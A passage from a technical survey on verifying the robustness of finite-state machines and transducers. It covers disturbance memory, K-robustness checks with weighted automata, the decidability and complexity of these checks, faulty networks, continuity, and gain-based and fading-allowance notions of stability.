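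Steinby gives a much tighter general bound for definite machines, |*Q*| − 1, which is 3 for the delay. The argument counts groups of states instead of pairs. Two states are in the same group at stage *n* if every sequence of *n* common inputs merges them. At stage 0, each state is in its own group. Later stages can only join groups, and once a stage changes nothing, no later stage does either. There are |*Q*| groups at the start, so at most |*Q*| − 1 stages can change anything. The argument doesn't depend on which inputs are controls and which are disturbances, so the bound also holds for every circuit that passes the newer test. For a machine with 1,000 states running at 1,000 ticks per second, it shortens the guaranteed recovery time from more than eight minutes to one second.

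| Machine | States | Bound from pairs | Bound from groups | Smallest *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latch | 2 | 1 | 1 | none |
| Sample-and-hold | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Detector for three 1s in a row | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Two-step delay | 4 | 6 | 3 | 2 |

The detector in the third row outputs 1 whenever the current input and the two before it are all 1. This example shows that the bound from groups cannot be improved in general.

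### The adder-subtractor

Doyen and colleagues apply their test to a four-bit adder-subtractor, which switches between adding and subtracting each time its mode signal goes high. The circuit has four one-bit adders, each passing its carry to the next. To subtract, it inverts every bit of the second number and adds 1, which gives the negative of that number in the usual binary encoding. For 4 − 3, it inverts 0011 to get 1100, adds 1 to get 1101, and adds this to 0100. Dropping the final carry leaves 0001. The adders have no memory, so the circuit's only state is one bit that records the current mode.

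If the designer trusts the mode signal, it counts as a control input, and only the eight bits of the two numbers count as disturbances. Both copies then receive the same mode signal and are always in the same mode. The search finds no pair of different states, so *b* is 0. A wrong bit in one of the numbers can make the result wrong only at that tick.

If noise can reach the mode signal, that signal counts as a disturbance, and the two copies can end up in different modes. After that, a 0 sent to both copies leaves their modes unchanged and a 1 switches both, so no later shared input can make the modes agree again. If both copies receive the numbers 4 and 3 at every tick, one outputs 7 whenever the other outputs 1. The latch, by contrast, recovers when it reads a 1.

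The repair is to use a signal that specifies the operation at every tick. This removes the stored mode, so *b* is 0 even when every input counts as a disturbance. However, the sender must now supply the correct mode at every tick. If the sender stores the mode in a bit that switches on command, a corrupted command causes the same lasting error one stage earlier, and a check of the adder-subtractor alone would not find it.

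### Limits of the test

The test gives a yes-or-no answer, and even the value of *b* is a poor measure of how good a circuit is. Doyen and colleagues describe two circuits that behave identically on expected inputs and have the same *b*. One takes the full *b* ticks to recover for only a few of the unexpected inputs, while the other takes that long for all of them. The first is clearly better, but the test doesn't distinguish between them. The test also ignores the size of an output error, so a throttle command that wrongly jumps from 10% to 100% counts the same as one that jumps to 11%.

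The number of errors makes no difference either, because the guarantee begins only after the last one. A single wrong input can affect *b* + 1 outputs. If *b* is 99, one error every 100 ticks could make every output wrong, even though 99% of the inputs are correct. A circuit that passes is still (*b* + 1)-robust under Hamming distance when the controls are the same, so the number of wrong outputs is at most *b* + 1 times the number of wrong inputs.

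The main practical difficulty is the number of states. Because *k* delay elements allow 2^*k* states, the search may have to cover about 2^(2*k* − 1) pairs of states. Ten elements give at most 523,776 pairs, which a computer can search easily, but 32 elements give about nine billion billion. More input wires also make the search larger. The adder-subtractor's eight data wires give 256 disturbance symbols and 65,536 ordered pairs of symbols. With 32-bit numbers, there would be 2^128 ordered pairs.

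A cleverer algorithm is unlikely to remove this difficulty in general. In their work on timed circuits, Henzinger and colleagues prove that checking *K*-robustness directly from a circuit diagram is PSPACE-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem solvable with memory polynomial in the input size. All known algorithms for PSPACE-complete problems take exponential time in the worst case.

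Their proof uses a small circuit that describes an enormous maze. The input spells out a route through the maze, and only a complete route to a target sets a latch. If no such route exists, the output is always 0. If one exists, a single bit at its last step determines whether the latch is set, and so whether the output stays at 1 from then on. Deciding whether the circuit is robust therefore also decides whether the maze has a route. The same circuit shows that testing for bounded disturbance memory is at least as hard, because *b* is 0 if there is no route and does not exist if there is one.

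Hardware engineers often use a model checker, a program that explores a design's reachable states. *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic* (2024) describes how to check that a processor does not leak secrets by giving the model checker two copies of the design with different secrets. A robustness check could also use two copies, with different disturbances up to some tick and identical inputs afterwards. The checker would look for outputs that still differ more than *b* ticks after the disturbances end.

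A complete search covers inputs of any length. When that takes too long, engineers can use bounded model checking, which covers only the states reachable within a chosen number of steps and could miss a latch that takes one more step to set. Fey, Sülflow and Drechsler also limit the number of steps when they assess how well circuits withstand brief internal faults, such as those caused by radiation. Their method gives lower and upper bounds on robustness instead of an exact answer.

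Designers can also check a large circuit in parts. Doyen and colleagues note that robust circuits form a robust circuit when connected without creating a new feedback loop. In a chain, the recovery times add up, so a block with *b* = 2 followed by one with *b* = 3 recovers within 5 ticks. If a chain has ten blocks with four delay elements each, each block has at most 120 pairs of states, whereas the whole chain could have 2^40 states. Checking the blocks separately works only if no block's output feeds a control input of another block. Otherwise, a disturbance could reach a signal that the separate checks assumed to be correct.

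## How can one check that the output changes at most K times as much as the input?

The test for bounded disturbance memory gives only a rough value of *K*. A circuit that recovers within *b* ticks is (*b* + 1)-robust under Hamming distance, so the test shows only that the two-step delay is 3-robust, although it is 1-robust. The test also rejects some *K*-robust circuits, such as the one that can hide a single error for a million ticks. Henzinger and colleagues give a method that checks any chosen *K* exactly. It works for every Mealy machine and many other transducers, but they prove that no algorithm works for all transducers.

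### K-robustness for transducers in general

Unlike Mealy machines, transducers in general may write several symbols or none in one step, and may reject some inputs. A transducer is functional if it never gives two different outputs for the same input. It can be functional without being deterministic. Aiswarya and colleagues give the example of a machine that copies its input if the last letter is *a* and otherwise writes nothing. It has to guess the last letter at the start, but it is functional because only the correct guess leads to an accepting run.

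For a functional transducer *T*, the *K*-robustness condition applies only to accepted inputs, and the input and output may use different distances:

*d*_out(*T*(*s*), *T*(*t*)) ≤ *K* · *d*_in(*s*, *t*)

whenever the input distance is finite. A designer might count wrong input symbols but weight output errors by their size. The condition on finite distances also allows for control inputs. If replacing one control symbol with another has an infinite penalty, the definition compares only inputs with the same controls.

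### Running two copies and keeping a total

The method runs two copies of the machine on different inputs and keeps a running total. At each tick, the total goes up by *K* times the difference between the two input symbols and down by the difference between the two output symbols. At the end, it equals

*K* · *d*_in(*s*, *t*) − *d*_out(*T*(*s*), *T*(*t*)),

so the machine fails exactly when some pair of inputs makes the total negative.

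This calculation can be done by a weighted automaton, a finite-state machine with a number, called a weight, on each transition. The value of a run is the sum of its weights, and the value of a sequence is the lowest value of any accepting run on it. Henzinger and colleagues combine four parts into one such automaton: two copies of the transducer, an automaton that measures the input distance, with its weights multiplied by *K*, and an automaton that measures the output distance, with its weights multiplied by −1. They check whether the combined automaton gives any sequence a value below zero.

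This question can be answered in polynomial time, even though there are infinitely many sequences. A machine with *n* states has *n*² ordered pairs of states, and the search treats each pair as a node in a graph. If the graph has a loop with a negative total, repeating the loop lowers the total without limit. Otherwise, the lowest total occurs on a path that visits no pair twice. Standard shortest-path algorithms handle both cases.

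The latch shows what a negative loop looks like. One copy reads a 1 followed by zeros, and the other reads only zeros.

| Tick | Inputs | Outputs | Weight | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | *K* − 1 | *K* − 1 |
| 2 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −1 | *K* − 2 |
| 3 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 0 | −1 | *K* − 3 |

From the second tick on, the two copies stay in the same pair of states and the total falls by 1 each tick. With *K* = 100, the total becomes negative at tick 101. A larger *K* only delays this, so the latch fails for every *K*.

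For the two-step delay, *K* = 1 is enough. Each copy stores its last two input bits. When the input bits differ, the total and the number of stored bits that differ both rise by 1. Two ticks later, the copies output those bits and both numbers fall by 1. The total therefore always equals the number of stored bits that differ, which cannot be negative. No smaller *K* works. With *K* = 0.9, one changed bit raises the total to 0.9, and two ticks later it falls to −0.1.

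Each check tests one value of *K*, and a binary search over *K* finds the smallest that works. Suppose two copies of a Mealy machine with |*Q*| states read inputs that differ in one symbol, and distance is measured by Hamming distance. If the copies can later go round a loop, reading the same symbols and returning to the same pair of states, on which their outputs differ, no *K* works. Otherwise, each time their outputs differ after the changed symbol, the copies leave a pair of states and never return to it, so one changed symbol can alter at most (|*Q*|² − |*Q*|)/2 + 1 outputs. For 1,000 states this limit is 499,501, so the binary search needs about 20 checks.

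### Discounted and average distances

The method also works for distances that discount later differences or average them over time. With a discount factor of 0.9, a difference at tick *i* is multiplied by 0.9^*i*. The latch is then 10-robust, because an error that lasts forever counts at most 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times as much as its first tick. If each wrong symbol has a penalty of 1, every other Mealy machine is 10-robust too, since outputs cannot differ before inputs do. As with the Cantor distance, a machine with lasting errors can therefore pass the check unless the designer requires a smaller *K*.

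Averaging has the opposite effect because it measures the long-run share of symbols that change, so changing one input bit counts as 0. In the latch, changing that bit can change every later output, which counts as 1, so the latch fails for every *K*.

Discounting also lets the method check some numerical functions. If the symbols are decimal digits and the discount factor is 1/10, an automaton can compute the ordinary difference between two numbers. Henzinger and colleagues describe transducers that add numbers, multiply them by constants or choose between two formulas based on a number's sign. Combinations of these transducers compute many piecewise-linear functions, and the method decides whether such a function is Lipschitz continuous with constant *K*.

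### Transducers whose output keeps pace with the input

The automaton has to read both inputs and both outputs side by side. This is easy if each copy writes one symbol per tick. If the output can get ahead of the input or fall behind it, the automaton needs a buffer to line them up. Henzinger and colleagues call a transducer synchronised if a buffer of some fixed size is always enough. A Mealy machine needs no buffer, and any functional transducer whose output always has the same length as its input is synchronised.

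An algorithm can test for this in polynomial time by examining the machine's loops. No loop may write more symbols than it reads, because repeating such a loop would fill any buffer. A loop may write fewer only if finitely many different outputs can follow it.

A transducer that writes two symbols for each one it reads fails this test, because after a thousand ticks its output is a thousand symbols ahead of its input. The designer can fix this by treating each pair of output symbols as a single symbol from a larger alphabet. This translation preserves distances, so the original machine is *K*-robust exactly when the translated one is. Henzinger and colleagues call this the isometry approach. They also use it for machines that ignore repeated letters, reducing an input such as baaaccaaab to bacab before the check.

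The method's second requirement is that all accepting runs of a distance automaton on the same pair of sequences give the same value. Without this condition, the problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Weighted Manhattan distance meets the condition because its automaton has one state and adds up penalties. Edit distance does not fit the method because an automaton would have to guess which symbols to match, and different guesses would give different totals.

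### Why no algorithm works for every transducer

Checking *K*-robustness is undecidable for transducers that are not synchronised, even if they are deterministic. Henzinger and colleagues prove this with the Post Correspondence Problem, which involves a set of tiles that each have one word on top and another below. The problem is to decide whether tiles from the set can be arranged, with repeats allowed, so that the top and bottom rows spell the same text. No algorithm can decide this for every set of tiles.

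Suppose tile 1 has *a* above *ab*, and tile 2 has *ba* above *a*. In the order 1, 2, both rows spell *aba*. The proof uses a transducer that reads tile numbers, each marked L or R. It writes the top words if all the marks are L and the bottom words if they are all R, then adds a $ sign at the end. It rejects any input that contains both L and R.

The penalties for differences satisfy the triangle inequality. In the outputs, the penalty is 2 for the same letter with different marks, and 1 for two different letters or a letter with nothing opposite it. In the inputs, the penalty for changing a tile's mark is the total number of letters on the tile's two halves, and the penalty for changing the mark on the final $ is 1. Replacing one tile with another has an infinite penalty, so the definition compares only inputs that list the same tiles.

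| Tiles | Output for L | Output for R | Input distance | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a$ | ab$ | 4 | 4 |
| 2, 1 | baa$ | aab$ | 7 | 6 |
| 1, 2 | aba$ | aba$ | 7 | 8 |

The input distance is always one less than the total length of the two outputs. The output distance can exceed the input distance only if every letter in one output matches the letter opposite it, which means that the tiles solve the puzzle. So the transducer is 1-robust exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and an algorithm that could check 1-robustness could also decide whether the puzzle has a solution. Rescaling the output distance gives the same result for any other fixed *K*.

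The two-copy method fails here because one copy's output can get arbitrarily far ahead of the other's. If it is 10,000 letters ahead, the automaton has to store those letters until the other output catches up. No finite number of states is enough for every case.

Deciding whether any *K* works can be easier than checking a given *K*. For functional transducers on finite sequences, Henzinger and colleagues show that this question is in co-NP, so every "no" answer has a short proof. The proof is a loop on which both copies read the same symbols but write words that keep disagreeing when repeated. The words may not be rotations of each other, such as *aab* and *abb*, or they may be rotations that start out of step, such as *ab* and *ba*. If there is no such loop, an algorithm can compute a *K* that works, though it may be much larger than necessary. The co-NP result assumes finite penalties,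 whereas the undecidability proof relies on infinite ones.

### Machines with several possible outputs

A nondeterministic transducer may give several outputs for one input, for example because its designer has left some choices open. The distance must then compare two sets of outputs. Henzinger and colleagues consider three ways to do this:

- The Hausdorff distance takes the output that is furthest from its nearest counterpart in the other set.
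- The closest-pair distance takes the smallest distance between an output in one set and an output in the other.
- The furthest-pair distance takes the largest.

*K*-robustness is undecidable under the first two distances, even for machines that write one symbol per tick, but it is decidable for those machines under the furthest-pair distance. The proof turns each free choice into an extra input symbol whose changes don't count toward the input distance. This makes the machine deterministic, so the two-copy method applies.

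The decidable case has limited use because a machine that can give two different outputs for the same input fails for every *K*. The input distance is then zero, but the furthest-pair distance is not. Only machines that give a single output for each input can pass, unless the designer counts some different outputs as equivalent.

### Limiting the size of the input change

For string transducers, Samanta and colleagues avoid the undecidability by limiting the input change. They call a transducer (*B*, *K*)-robust if, whenever the input changes by at most *B*, the output changes by at most *K* times as much. They argue that it makes little sense to constrain the output once the input is too noisy. Their method covers edit distance and weighted Manhattan distance.

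For each input change δ up to *B*, the algorithm builds a machine that accepts only counterexamples. One part accepts pairs of inputs at distance exactly δ, a second runs two copies of the transducer, and a third accepts pairs of outputs more than *K*δ apart. If none of these machines accepts anything, the output changes at most *K* times as much as the input for every input change up to *B*.

Under weighted Manhattan distance, the first and third parts each use a counter. The first part's counter starts at δ, falls by the penalty for each mismatch, and must end at exactly zero. The third part's counter starts at *K*δ, and there is a violation if it falls below zero. Once either counter starts to fall, it never rises again. This restriction makes the machines easy to check, whereas checking machines with two unrestricted counters is undecidable because they can simulate any computer program.

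If the transducer writes irregular amounts of output, a symbol from one copy may arrive long before the symbol it should match. The algorithm does not have to store all the output in between, because *K*δ + 1 mismatches, each with a penalty of at least 1, are enough to prove a violation. It guesses the positions of these mismatches at the start, counts down to each one and stores only the symbols found there.

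Computing edit distance takes more memory. To check whether the distance exceeds δ, the algorithm needs only the cells within δ places of the diagonal in the usual table of distances between prefixes. It stores those cells and the last δ symbols of each string. The number of states can still grow in proportion to (δ|Σ|)^(4δ), where |Σ| is the alphabet size. For 256 symbols and δ = 2, this expression is about 5 × 10²¹.

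For transducers with irregular output, the edit-distance check first looks for loops on which the two copies of the transducer write different amounts. Each repetition of such a loop widens the gap between the output lengths while the inputs stay only δ apart, so the transducer fails the check. If there is no such loop, one output can get only a limited distance ahead of the other, so a finite memory can compare them.

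For many machines, checking *B* = 1 is enough. If a functional transducer accepts every input and each edit counts as 1, a large change can be made one edit at a time, as with Mealy machines under Hamming distance. The undecidability proof does not apply to these machines because it uses a transducer that rejects most inputs.

### Networks with faulty channels

Errors can also arise inside a system, when its parts communicate over unreliable links. *Robustness Analysis of Networked Systems* (Samanta, Deshmukh and Chaudhuri) models the parts as Mealy machines that run on a common clock. Each internal channel can delete a symbol or replace it with another. The designer sets a limit δ on the number of errors in each channel and a limit ε on the change in each output. The network is (δ, ε)-robust if no allowed combination of errors changes any output by more than its limit.

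For example, a network might send each bit over three channels to a voter, which outputs the majority value. If only one channel can have errors, they never change the output, so ε = 0 is enough. If each channel can have one error, two errors might occur at the same tick and make one output wrong, so ε must be 1. If the voter feeds a latch, that one wrong bit can corrupt every later output, so no ε works.

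The algorithm again runs two copies, now with the same external input. One copy runs without errors, while in the other the algorithm may insert an error at any moment, using a counter for each channel to enforce that channel's limit. It then searches for a run in which the outputs differ by more than ε.

Samanta and colleagues prove that this check takes time polynomial in the size of the network when distance is the number of differing positions. For edit distance, the time is also exponential in ε. But "size" includes the number of joint states, which is the product of all the machines' state counts and the number of possible channel contents. Ten machines with ten states each have 10 billion joint states even before counting channel contents, and running two copies of the network squares that number.

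### Systems that run in continuous time

Timed transducers have clocks as well as states, and their rules can depend on how much time has passed since an event. The two-copy method again needs the numbers of input and output events to stay close, so Henzinger and colleagues require them to differ by at most a fixed number *N* in any interval of time. For these timed-synchronised transducers, checking *K*-robustness under the timed Manhattan distance is PSPACE-complete.

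The result is the same for the accumulated delay distance if every symbol lasts for some minimum time and no event is delayed by more than a fixed amount. Without these limits, the automaton might have to store any number of events until their counterparts arrive.

The Skorokhod distance is harder to use because the automaton has to guess how to stretch one timeline to fit the other. Henzinger and colleagues use a version that sums the time shifts over the whole signal and adds the timed Manhattan distance that remains after stretching. Their check of *K*-robustness is exact if they use this distance for the input and the timed Manhattan distance for the output. If the output distance also requires guessing, their procedure may reject a robust system but never accepts a non-robust one. For signals whose values differ by at most 1, this version equals the timed Manhattan distance, so it is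 no more tolerant of delays.

For circuits without a common clock, the problem reduces to the discrete problem if every delay is a whole number of time units. If the unit is one second, for example, the output at 7.3 seconds can depend only on the inputs at 7.3, 6.3, 5.3 seconds and so on. A continuous run is then a collection of discrete runs, one for each fractional part of the time. If the output changes more than *K* times as much as the input over the whole run, it also does so in at least one of the discrete runs. The algorithm therefore only needs to check inputs that change at whole time units.

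### Continuity on infinite sequences

Every function is continuous under Hamming distance, but functions on infinite sequences can be discontinuous under the Cantor distance, which can be arbitrarily small. A function is continuous under the Cantor distance if, for every input and every *i*, some finite prefix of the input determines the first *i* output symbols. Every Mealy machine satisfies this condition, but a function whose output depends on input far in the future may not.

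Dave, Filiot and colleagues (2019), in *Deciding the Computability of Regular Functions over Infinite Words*, give a simple example of a function that no machine reading the input symbol by symbol can compute. The function outputs *c* forever if the input is *a* forever, and *d* forever if the input ever switches from *a* to *b* for good. Even after a million *a*s, the first output symbol remains unknown, because a *b* might arrive later.

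A regular function is continuous if and only if it is computable. Regular functions are those that a finite-state machine can compute if it may move back and forth over its input and test properties of what lies ahead. A function is computable here if a machine with unlimited working memory can produce ever longer correct parts of the output as it reads more input.

An algorithm can decide continuity for all regular functions. If a transducer can compute the function in one pass by guessing about later input, the problem is in NLOGSPACE, a class of problems that need very little memory and take polynomial time. Dave and colleagues search for two runs whose outputs already disagree and which then read the same symbols around a loop. Repeating the loop makes the inputs agree over an arbitrarily long stretch, but the outputs still disagree.

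Uniform continuity, which is also decidable, requires a bound, the same for all inputs, on how many input symbols are needed to determine a given number of output symbols. Suppose a function accepts only inputs that start with some *a*s and then contain either *b* forever or *c* forever, and it outputs whichever letter comes after the *a*s. It is continuous because a machine can wait for that letter, but it is not uniformly continuous because no fixed number of input symbols is always enough to determine the first output.

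Neither property limits how long an error lasts, since even the latch has both.

### Comparing two machines on one input

A related problem is to compare two machines that read the same input. Aiswarya and colleagues define the distance between two functional transducers as the largest distance between their outputs on any input. In one example, the first machine shortens each run of equal bits to one bit, and the second does the same and then inverts each bit. On 0011, they output 01 and 10. The Hamming distance between the machines is infinite because longer inputs can produce more and more mismatches, but the edit distance is 2.

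Aiswarya and colleagues show that an algorithm can compute the edit distance between any two functional transducers. It first examines the loops of the two transducers running together. The distance is finite only if the words the transducers write on each loop are rotations of each other, as *aabb* and *bbaa* are. The algorithm then tests whether the distance is at most 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Once a test succeeds, a binary search finds the exact value.

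*Edit Distance of Finite-Valued Transducers* extends this result to transducers that give at most a fixed number of outputs for each input. Without such a limit, no algorithm can compute the distance, because a distance of zero means the transducers are equivalent, and equivalence is undecidable. The paper also defines a relative distance between a transducer and a specification that allows several outputs. This is the largest number of edits, over all inputs, needed to turn the transducer's output into the nearest allowed output. A transducer whose outputs are always close to allowed ones therefore gets a small distance, rather than just being judged incorrect.

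Two machines can be close without being robust. For example, a latch and a copy of it that responds one tick late differ in at most one output, but neither is robust. Two robust machines can also be infinitely far apart, such as one that always outputs 0 and one that always outputs 1.

Closeness does help to transfer a robustness proof from one machine to another. Suppose *S* is *K*-robust and the outputs of *T* are always within distance *c* of those of *S*. By the triangle inequality,

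*d*(*T*(*s*), *T*(*t*)) ≤ *K* · *d*(*s*, *t*) + 2*c*.

*T* is therefore (*K* + 2*c*)-robust if different inputs are always at least 1 apart. An engineer who replaces a verified machine with a slightly different one does not have to verify the new one from scratch.

The newer methods can also find the smallest *K* under edit distance for a functional transducer that accepts every input. Aiswarya and colleagues show how to compute the largest edit distance between any two words that a transducer pairs. One can build a second transducer that pairs the functional transducer's outputs for every two inputs one edit apart. The largest distance between paired outputs is the smallest *K*, and if it is infinite, no *K* works.

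### Complexity of the checks

The table lists the main results. EXPSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with an exponential amount of memory.

| System | Question and distance | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Mealy machine | *K*-robust, weighted Manhattan with small penalties | NLOGSPACE |
| Synchronised transducer | *K*-robust, distances that give one value on every run | Polynomial time |
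| Deterministic transducer in general | *K*-robust, weighted Manhattan | Undecidable |
| Functional transducer, finite inputs | Robust for some *K*, weighted Manhattan | co-NP |
| Nondeterministic transducer, one symbol per tick | *K*-robust, Hausdorff or closest pair | Undecidable |
| Nondeterministic transducer, one symbol per tick | *K*-robust, furthest pair | Decidable |
| Mealy machine | (*B*, *K*)-robust, weighted Manhattan | NLOGSPACE |
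| Mealy machine | (*B*, *K*)-robust, edit | PSPACE |
| Functional transducer | (*B*, *K*)-robust, weighted Manhattan | PSPACE |
| Functional transducer | (*B*, *K*)-robust, edit | EXPSPACE |
| Network of Mealy machines | (δ, ε)-robust, Hamming | Polynomial in the number of joint states |
| Network of Mealy machines | (δ, ε)-robust, edit | As above, and exponential in ε |
| Timed-synchronised transducer | *K*-robust, timed Manhattan | PSPACE-complete |
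| Circuit without a common clock | *K*-robust, timed Manhattan | PSPACE-complete |
| One-pass function on infinite sequences | Continuous, Cantor | NLOGSPACE |
| Regular function on infinite sequences | Continuous, Cantor | Decidable |
| Two functional transducers | Distance between them, edit | Computable in doubly exponential space |
| Two finite-valued transducers | Distance between them, edit | Computable |
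| Two transducers in general | Distance between them, edit | Not computable |

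## How can a system be shown to stay close to normal behaviour and then return to it?

*K*-robustness limits how many outputs a wrong input can change, but the last change can come arbitrarily late. Bounded disturbance memory limits how long the effect of an error can last, regardless of the error's size. Control engineers usually want to limit both the size and the duration of the effect. They call a system input-output stable if bounded disturbances cause bounded deviations and the effect of an isolated disturbance dies out. Researchers have adapted this idea to discrete systems in two ways. One compares the total output with the total input, and the other limits the deviation each disturbance may cause, with a limit that shrinks over time.

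### Comparing total output with total input

Engineers describe an amplifier by its gain, the largest factor by which it can multiply a signal. Tarraf, Dahleh and Megretski, in *Stability of Deterministic Finite State Machines*, define a similar quantity for finite-state machines. They write every input and output symbol as a whole number, with 0 for the normal value. A machine with inputs *u* and outputs *y* is gain stable if there are constants *C* and γ such that, from any starting state and for every *T*,

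|*y*(0)| + … + |*y*(*T*)| ≤ *C* + γ · (|*u*(0)| + … + |*u*(*T*)|).

The constant *C* covers outputs that result from the starting state alone. The gain is the smallest γ that works.

A finite machine is gain stable exactly when, from any starting state, its output eventually stays at 0 if its input stays at 0. If the output never settled, the left side of the gain inequality would grow without limit while the right side stayed fixed. Conversely, if no γ satisfies the inequality, the machine must have a loop of states that produces nonzero outputs on zero input, so its output may never settle.

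To check this, Tarraf and colleagues look for a function *V* that gives each state a number of at least 0. On zero input, *V* must never rise, and it must fall by at least 1 whenever the output is not 0. Since *V* starts at a finite value and cannot go below 0, only finitely many outputs can be nonzero. Finding *V* is a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy a list of linear inequalities, with one unknown for each state. For the two-step delay, *V* can be the number of 1s in memory. No *V* exists for the latch, because on zero input the state "1 seen" outputs 1 and leads back to itself, so *V* would have to fall while the state stayed the same.

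Tarraf (2006), in *A Finite State Machine Framework for Robust Analysis and Control*, computes the gain by giving each transition a weight of γ times the input, minus the output. The gain is the smallest γ for which no loop has a negative total weight. For a machine with *n* states and few input symbols, checking one value of γ takes time proportional to *n*², and repeatedly halving the range of possible values finds the gain to any desired accuracy.

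Gain stability is a weak guarantee, as a three-state machine from the work of Tarraf and colleagues shows.

| State | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | C |
| B | 0 | B | A |
| C | 1 | B | B |

Only the loop A, C, B produces a 1, and each pass around it needs at least two input 1s, so the gain is 1/2. By this measure the machine weakens its input. But starting from A, the input 1111111 gives 0100100, and 0111111 gives 0010010. If the 1s continue, the single wrong bit changes two outputs in every three forever. Tarraf and colleagues conclude that a finite gain is little guide to a machine's sensitivity to disturbances.

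### Comparing two runs

Incremental stability compares two runs of the same machine, which may have different inputs and starting states. Up to any tick, the number of differing outputs must be at most a constant plus γ times the number of differing inputs. Tarraf and colleagues also require the output to settle at 0 on zero input.

This resembles *K*-robustness under Hamming distance, except that the two copies may start in any two states. The sample-and-hold circuit is 2-robust but fails this stricter test, because if one copy counts as odd the ticks that the other counts as even, their outputs can differ forever.

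The same research introduced external stability, which requires that a machine's outputs eventually stop depending on its starting state. The definition in the 2005 paper on finite-state machines requires a fixed time, the same for every input, after which any two copies of the machine that receive the same input give the same outputs. The paper then states that external and incremental stability are equivalent for finite machines. However, its proof shows only that the outputs eventually agree for each input, not that one fixed time works for every input.

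The circuit in which an error can stay hidden for a million ticks is a counterexample, once its outputs are relabelled so that 0 is the normal value. It is incrementally stable, because any two of its outputs differ in at most two places, but those differences can come arbitrarily late. Tarraf and colleagues later defined a machine as externally unstable only if two runs on the same input keep differing forever, at intervals of bounded length. This definition avoids the problem and makes the two properties equivalent for finite machines.

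The linear program for incremental stability needs a value of *V* for every pair of states, so a machine with 1,000 states has a million unknowns. Tarraf and colleagues warned in 2005 that this might be impractical for many machines. *A Framework for Robust Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets* (2008) replaces the linear program with a search for cycles of negative total weight. The search's running time is polynomial in the size of the machine and does not depend on the size of the weights.

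Incremental stability applies directly to communications. Convolutional codes protect a data stream by adding redundant symbols. Engineers call an encoder catastrophic if two encoded streams that differ in finitely many symbols can represent data streams that differ in infinitely many. A few transmission errors could then corrupt the decoded data forever. This cannot happen if the map from encoded streams back to data is incrementally stable.

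Even a stable physical system can lose the property when a sensor rounds its output. Tarraf and colleagues give the example *x*(*t* + 1) = *x*(*t*)/2 + *u*(*t*), with a sensor that reports 0 for values from −2 up to 2 and 4 for values from 2 up to 6. If *u* is always 1, a run that starts at 0 approaches 2 from below and a run that starts at 4 approaches it from above. The sensor therefore always reports 0 for the first run and 4 for the second, even though the runs keep getting closer.

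### Gain in feedback loops

The small gain theorem bounds the output of two systems connected in a loop. Each system must satisfy a gain inequality, and the signals between the systems must have matching weights in the two inequalities. Adding the inequalities then cancels those signals and leaves a bound that relates the loop's external output to its external input. An engineer can use the theorem to replace a complicated machine with a simple finite model plus an unknown part of bounded gain, and then design the controller for the simple model.

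Tarraf and colleagues apply the theorem to a queue of data packets. Over any interval, the number of arrivals is at most α times the interval's length plus a burst of β. The queue stays finite if the server handles at least α packets per tick. For example, if α = 3, β = 5 and the server handles three packets per tick, a queue that starts empty never exceeds five packets.

### An allowance that fades

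Tabuada, Balkan and colleagues (2012), in *Input-output robustness for discrete systems*, took a different approach, which Rungger and Tabuada later extended to systems with both digital and physical parts. The designer assigns a cost to each disturbance and to each deviation from nominal behaviour. The system is input-output dynamically stable if, at every tick *t*,

*O*(*t*) ≤ the largest value of μ(γ(*I*(*t*′)), *t* − *t*′) over all ticks *t*′ from 0 to *t*.

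The symbols have the following meanings:

- *I*(*t*′) is the cost of the disturbance at tick *t*′, and is 0 if there is none.
- *O*(*t*) is the cost of the deviation at tick *t*, and is 0 during nominal behaviour.
- γ converts the cost of a disturbance into the largest deviation it may cause. It is continuous and increasing, and γ(0) = 0.
- μ(*c*, *s*) is what remains of an allowance *c* after *s* ticks. It starts at *c* and shrinks towards 0.

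Suppose γ(*c*) = 2*c* and the allowance halves at each tick. The table shows a disturbance of cost 3 and a later one of cost 1.

| Tick | Disturbance cost | Allowance | Largest whole-number deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

If deviations have whole-number costs, the system must be back to normal three ticks after the first disturbance. When allowances overlap, only the largest counts. At tick 4, for example, the first disturbance still allows a deviation of 0.375, but the second allows 2, so the limit is 2. Even if disturbances of cost 3 arrived at every tick, the deviation could not exceed 6.

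The two-step delay satisfies the inequality if the data count as control inputs and a flipped bit counts as a disturbance of size 1. The wrong output, also of size 1, comes two ticks after the flip. If the allowance halves at each tick, a quarter of it remains by then, so γ(*c*) = 4*c* is enough but γ(*c*) = 2*c* is not. The latch fails for every choice of γ and μ, because one flip can make its output wrong forever. The circuit with the hidden error also fails, because its single wrong output can come long after any allowance has faded.

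If a finite machine's costs depend only on the current state and input, its deviation cost has a largest possible value, so a steep enough γ bounds it, provided the machine never deviates before the first disturbance. Requiring bounded deviations therefore rules out few such machines. It is more useful to know how steep γ must be and how quickly the effect of a disturbance fades.

### Do bounds on totals require recovery?

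Rungger and Tabuada compare their inequality with earlier definitions by Tarraf and colleagues and by Bloem and colleagues, which allow a deviation proportional to the disturbance. They argue that these definitions do not require the effect of a sporadic disturbance to disappear over time.

A gain-stable machine must return to output 0 if its input stays at 0, and under one of Bloem and colleagues' definitions, finitely many wrong inputs cannot cause infinitely many wrong outputs. However, a bound on totals sets no deadline for recovery when the system also has control inputs. The circuit with the hidden error satisfies such a bound and can still produce its wrong output a million ticks late.

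A bound on totals also lets unused allowance accumulate. Suppose γ is 1 and a disturbance of size 1 occurs at every tick for an hour, at 1,000 ticks per second. The bound would permit a single deviation of 3.6 million at the end, whereas a fading allowance with γ(*c*) = *c* would never permit more than 1.

The fading inequality is the stronger condition, at least when γ is a multiple of *c* and the allowance halves at each tick. In the worked example, the deviations after a disturbance of cost 3 add up to at most 6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12. The total deviation is therefore at most four times the total disturbance.

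### Self-stabilisation

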